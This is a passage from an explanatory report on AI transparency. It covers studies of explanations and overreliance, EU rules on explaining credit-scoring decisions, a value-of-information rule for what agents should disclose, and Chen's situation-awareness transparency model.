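An AI's stated reasons don't necessarily help users catch its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People decided whether reviews were positive or negative, and answered questions from an American law-school admission test. They did better with the AI's help than alone, but adding explanations to its answer and confidence didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

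This is the opposite of calibrated reliance, and it would be a strong argument against explanations if it held everywhere. But Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by checking. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI that sometimes pointed to the wrong one. When the maze was hard, drawing the AI's proposed route on it made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, because following a line to see whether it hits a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. In an easy maze the route made little difference, since people could check the exit without it. They also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them more money.

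The two findings are compatible because some explanations are easier to check than others. Checking an argument for an answer to a legal puzzle takes nearly as much work as solving the puzzle, so a busy reader goes by how convincing the argument sounds. A mistake in a line drawn through a maze is easy to see. An assistant that tells a tenant she can leave with a month's notice should therefore quote the clause in her lease that allows it. A paragraph of legal reasoning would look more thorough but would be harder for her to check.

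In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a language model, with and without explanations and sources. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions suggests that an operator shouldn't remove inconsistencies from a model's explanation before showing it, because they are among the few warning signs that a non-expert can spot.

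The same problem arises with agents' plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by card. The agent wrote a plan, and users could take part in both the planning and the execution. The agents worked well when the plan was good and the user helped carry it out, but users too easily trusted plans that only looked plausible.

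That seems at odds with how Anthropic's users rejected their coding agent's plans far more often than its single commands. But a wrong goal in a plan is easier to spot than a wrong detail. A user may not notice that step four will charge the wrong card unless the agent shows her the card number and the amount.

### What European law asks of an explanation

In the Austrian credit case, C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice also asked for roughly this kind of explanation, one that a person can check. European data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to provide this information. The remaining question was what the company should have provided.

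The court held that it isn't enough to send the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible, and a formula, like the program code in the loan example, is faithful but not explicit. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must describe its procedure and principles in a way that lets people understand which of their personal data it used. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

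The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) also concerned whether the explanation was true. The case's official keywords include verifying "the accuracy of the information provided". The Vienna court had noticed that the information the customer received indicated good credit, although the real assessment had counted against her, so clearer writing would not have made the explanation useful.

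Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret, but under the ruling a company can't decide that for itself. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's and decides how much she may see. National law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision had done. The full title of CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* summarizes the result, adding that the company must explain the algorithm.

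Besides protecting secrets, this arrangement lets an authority check the explanation against the real calculation, which the customer could never do. The drawback is delay. In a dispute over a cheap phone contract, the Vienna court's questions reached Luxembourg in March 2022, and the answer came almost three years later.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a second right. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main points. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, exams and consumer credit, but Article 86 excludes the annex's critical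 infrastructure systems.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the Austrian customer would still rely on the GDPR. The new right matters more to someone whose loan officer made the final decision but relied on a model's rating, because the GDPR right is aimed at fully automated decisions. According to an opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the practical effect will probably be limited for this reason. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively, the standard the court had set under the GDPR.

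Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated this October). The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, did not change Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so the right does not yet cover any system. A customer could answer that the annex already lists the systems. The text doesn't clearly settle the matter, so people refused credit before December 2027 have a stronger claim under the GDPR.

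Both rights are hard to satisfy when a language model made the decision. A bank could have the model write a letter giving its reasons, but the hint experiments give the bank no grounds for promising that the letter is true. The bank could instead use the method of those experiments, changing one fact in the application and running each version several times because the model's answers vary. If the model refuses the applicant in 19 runs out of 20, but approves her in 18 out of 20 once her two missed payments are removed, the bank can tell her that those payments made the difference. She can then dispute that reason, for example by proving that she paid on time. This method finds only the causes that the bank thinks to test, so the bank should also vary facts that ought to make no difference, such as her first name.

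## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A person whom a bank refuses credit needs reasons full enough to dispute. A driver taking back the wheel needs one short reason, such as a closed lane, and has no time for more. The table compares nine kinds of information across the five forms of human-agent system, using four labels:

- Law: European law or the UN's vehicle rules require at least part of it.
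- Owed: the user has a claim to it whatever she decides.
- Decision: she could choose badly without it.
- Not needed: she can usually do without it.

If more than one label fits, the cell gives whichever comes first in this order. Personal assistants include phone assistants and shops' agents. The car has a person in the driver's seat.

| | Personal assistant | Recommender | Tutor | Home robot | Car |
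|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and controller | Law | Not needed | Law | Owed | Law |
| Abilities and limits | Decision | Not needed | Decision | Decision | Law |
| Present state and next action | Decision | Not needed | Not needed | Decision | Law |
| Constraints and consequences | Decision | Not needed | Decision | Decision | Decision |
| Reasons | Decision | Law | Not needed | Decision | Decision |
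| Confidence | Decision | Not needed | Decision | Decision | Decision |
| Payment, if anyone pays | Owed | Law | Owed | Owed | Owed |
| Recording | Law | Law | Law | Law | Law |
| Outcome and errors | Owed | Not needed | Owed | Owed | Law |

The legal entries don't apply in every country. The other entries are judgements based on the evidence from each case, and some are debatable.

Users of a recommender need the least information. A list of tents obviously comes from software, and nothing happens until the customer picks one, so she doesn't need six of the nine kinds. European law covers the other three. If the software also buys the tent, as Amazon's Buy for Me does, it belongs in the personal-assistant column, and the customer needs to know what it is about to do and whether it succeeded.

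The law helps least with the home robot. Article 50 of the AI Act, on which the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines in July, requires providers to tell people they are dealing with a machine. But it doesn't appear to require 1X to disclose that a person is steering the robot, which people in the house can't see for themselves.

Recording is the only row with the same label throughout. Under the GDPR, a company that collects personal data has to tell people what it collects, why, and how long it will keep the data. According to the European Commission, the AI Act also requires telling people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them into groups by physical features. For example, a taxi company would have to tell passengers if its cameras judged whether they were angry.

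Any payment from a sponsor also matters in every case. The tutors, robots and cars had no known sponsors, but a taxi's assistant that suggests nearby coffee shops could easily get one.

Reasons are harder to classify. Students who opened explanations of their hints didn't learn measurably more, so the tutor's cell is marked "not needed". A student who fails an exam graded by software would have a much stronger claim to reasons. The car column also changes for a taxi passenger, who can do little with the car's confidence in its own driving but may need to know whether she can get out during a long stop.

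More cells may become "law" once the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the rules will apply to AI inside regulated products, such as robot-assisted surgical devices, from August 2028.

### When a fact is worth the attention it costs

Sixteen of the 45 cells are marked "decision". An agent that disclosed everything in them at every step would exhaust its user, as the social media agent did with its dozens of updates. One general rule would be to disclose a fact when its value to the user's decision outweighs the attention it takes.

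The value of information is the difference between what the user can expect if she chooses with the fact and what she can expect if she chooses without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. In symbols:

*V* = E[max *U*(*a*, *s*)] − max E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

Here *a* is the user's choice, *s* is the fact she doesn't know, and *U* is how much the result is worth to her. E is an average over the possible facts, weighted by how likely each one is, and max means she picks the best choice. In the first term she learns the fact before choosing, while in the second she chooses without knowing it. If *c* is the burden of reading the disclosure, the agent should disclose the fact when *V* is greater than *c*.

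In an invented order like the one with the garden hose, a customer would gain 20 by cancelling an item, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the cancellation also removes goods worth 60 to her. If she doesn't know whether it will, she cancels, because her expected gain is 20 − 0.3 × 60 = 2, compared with 0 for leaving the order alone.

If the agent tells her what the cancellation will remove, she goes ahead only when it removes nothing else. Her expected value is then 0.7 × 20, or 14, which is 12 more than without the disclosure. If the effort of reading one sentence subtracts 1 from that gain, the agent clearly should write the sentence.

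Changing the numbers shows what the value depends on:

| Situation | Acting blind | Acting informed | Value of the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of losing goods worth 60 | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| 50% chance of losing goods worth 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2% chance of losing goods worth 60 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| 30% chance of losing goods worth 10 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

In the second row, the risk is so high that an uninformed customer doesn't cancel her order, and the disclosure helps by telling her when she can safely cancel. In the third, the risk is too low to justify a sentence that costs 1 to read. In the last, she would cancel either way, so the fact wouldn't help her decide, though she might like to know it.

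A shop's agent can do better than these averages because it has already read the order. If the order contains other goods, telling the customer saves her 40, which is the 60 she would lose minus the 20 she would gain; otherwise, telling her changes nothing. The agent can therefore tell her in the three cases out of ten where it matters and stay silent in the other seven, much as the selective voice in *When2Talk* stayed silent about pedestrians. This works only if the agent reliably speaks when it should, because the customer will take silence as a sign that she can go ahead.

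Dong and colleagues used the same calculation to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. The agent estimates how likely each of the user's possible intentions is, predicts her answers, and works out how much each answer would improve its final choice. It subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and acts once no question is expected to improve the choice by more than the penalty. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

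A correct diagnosis counted for ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal, so the agent had more reason to ask questions when diagnosing. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level wouldn't account for this difference. But the researchers chose the penalty for each question, so the experiments don't show how much attention real people are willing to give.

### What people do with the information

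The formula also assumes that the user makes the best use of what she learns. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information under the same assumption, but warns that people may misinterpret an AI's recommendation or give it too much or too little weight.

The gap between the value information offers and the value people get from it can be large. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a task in which people and an AI judged videos of faces. The AI's predictions provided about 65 per cent of the possible information value, while people's unaided decisions provided about 15 per cent. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions still provided only about 30 per cent. Likewise, if the customer takes in the warning about her order only half the time, the warning is worth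 6 to her instead of 12.

In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of showing AI advice on each case as how often people got the case wrong without the advice minus how often they got it wrong with it. The value is negative when the advice increases errors. They proved that if a system can show advice on only a limited share of cases, it should choose those where the value is highest, and show no advice where the value is negative.

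In their data, people judging whether emails were fraudulent were right about 79 per cent of the time alone and 76 per cent with advice on every email. On noisy photographs, advice raised accuracy from 77 to 85 per cent. The researchers trained a policy to predict where advice would help. When it could show advice on at most 30 per cent of emails, accuracy reached about 81 per cent, higher than with advice always or never shown. A simpler policy showed advice on the cases that were hardest for the software. On emails it never did better than showing no advice, so the hardest cases aren't necessarily the ones where advice helps.

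Giacchetta and colleagues then had 545 people classify 20 items each. Some asked for advice when they wanted it, and others got it when the policy chose. The policy did better on photographs, with 80 per cent accuracy against 77, but not on emails. People followed advice on emails 96 per cent of the time if they had asked for it, and 85 per cent if they hadn't. Those who asked were probably less sure of their own answers, which may explain part of the gap. People may also pay less attention to information they didn't request. If so, agents have another reason to build warnings into their questions, as the agent that explained the hose order did.

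### Where the rule fails

The rule suits most cells marked "decision", but it gives the wrong answer in three kinds of case.

A restaurant employee who would take a booking from anyone makes the same choice whether or not she knows the caller is a machine. The rule therefore gives that fact no value for her, yet she may still be entitled to it. The result is even worse if she would hang up on a machine, because the rule counts the user's decision, not the employee's, and the user gets a table if the agent keeps quiet.

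Assigning a value to not being deceived could rescue the rule, but the calculation would then add nothing to the argument. The value would determine the result, and people would choose that value based on whether they already believed in the duty.

With a tutor, the value of an answer depends on the time frame. If Maya has to solve an equation now, the solution is the most valuable thing the tutor could tell her, but over a whole term it may harm her. This tradeoff is called the assistance dilemma. Once Maya has seen the answer, she can't ignore it, and she has lost the chance to work it out. Her case therefore falls outside the standard theory, in which free information can't make a rational person worse off because she can always ignore it.

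The rule still works here if the tutor also counts later results. Suppose an answer gains Maya 1 mark today but lowers her score by 0.2 marks on each of ten later problems. She ends up 1 mark worse off, so the tutor should give a hint instead. But the tutor would need to know those later losses for each student, and researchers can barely estimate them for a whole class.

Conflicts of interest are harder to fix because the operator is the one who weighs the benefit of disclosure against the burden on the user. Suppose that telling a customer about a sponsor is worth 12 to her but would lose the shop a sale worth 5. The shop can't honestly count its own loss, but it can claim that customers are busy and put the burden on their attention at 13, which would justify not telling her. Nobody can observe that burden directly, so the claim is hard to disprove, and the shop's staff may even believe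 it.

An operator therefore shouldn't use the rule to decide whether to disclose its own payments. Legislators can decide this in advance, as the EU did with advertising labels, or impose a duty of loyalty. The same problem affects reports of an agent's mistakes, since an operator may not want customers to hear about those either.

### Chen's model of agent transparency

The rule helps an agent decide whether a fact is worth disclosing, but doesn't list the facts to consider. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, provides such a list for people who supervise military robots. It adapts Endsley's three stages of situation awareness into three levels of information. The examples below are for a robot that carries a squad's supplies.

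| Level | What the agent discloses | Example | Matching rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | It is going around an obstacle | Present state and next action |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Saving time is its top priority | Reasons, constraints |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | It will arrive in about ten minutes, with little fuel left | Consequences, confidence |

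In Endsley's account, each stage of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, and say that a person in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the likely outcome. They also don't expect transparency to increase trust. A good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less, which is the same idea as calibrated reliance.

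Chen and colleagues expect more information to mean more work for the reader. The value-of-information rule subtracts this work from the benefit of showing a detail, but Chen's model has no threshold at which a detail stops being worth showing. The two fit together reasonably well, since a designer could use Chen's levels to list what might matter, then use the value of information to choose from the list.

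*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the levels help. Participants directed a team of unmanned vehicles in a simulation. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of each eight missions, outside information, such as what the commander wanted, made the agent's recommendation wrong.

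Participants were most accurate with all three levels. They accepted more of the agent's correct recommendations, rejected more of its wrong ones, and trusted it more. Their workload and response time did not increase, although earlier studies had found that transparency increased both. The participants were college students in a laboratory, however. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research, reports that people in a later version of the experiment also did best with the most information, at no greater workload, but took longer to respond.

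In another case from the review, a single extra detail did harm. An agent called RoboLeader suggested new routes for a convoy. In one version it gave no reason, in another it wrote "Dense fog ahead", and in a third it added that the report of fog was an hour old. When participants knew little about the alternative route, the short reason made them less likely to accept bad suggestions, but those who also saw the report's age did about as badly as those who got no reason.

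The age of the report is valuable in theory, because fog may lift within an hour, but according to the review, participants may not have known what to make of it. A designer who calculated the detail's value to an ideal user would have included it, but testing it on people would have led the designer to leave it out or explain it. "The fog may have cleared" might have worked better than "1 hour".

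The model also leaves out several rows of the table. The original version covers the agent's abilities only through its chance of success. The 2018 revision adds the agent's limits and past errors, and it partly covers who is in control by showing which tasks belong to the agent and which to the person. Neither version covers whether the user is talking to a machine, who is paying the operator, or what the agent records, and neither has a separate place for reporting, after the task, what the agent changed or got wrong.

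These gaps make sense for soldiers, who know their robot is a machine and don't have to wonder whether it has a sponsor. They matter more for consumers, because all eight cells marked "owed" are in the rows the model omits or only partly covers. A shop could follow all three levels and explain every step of a purchase without mentioning its commission.
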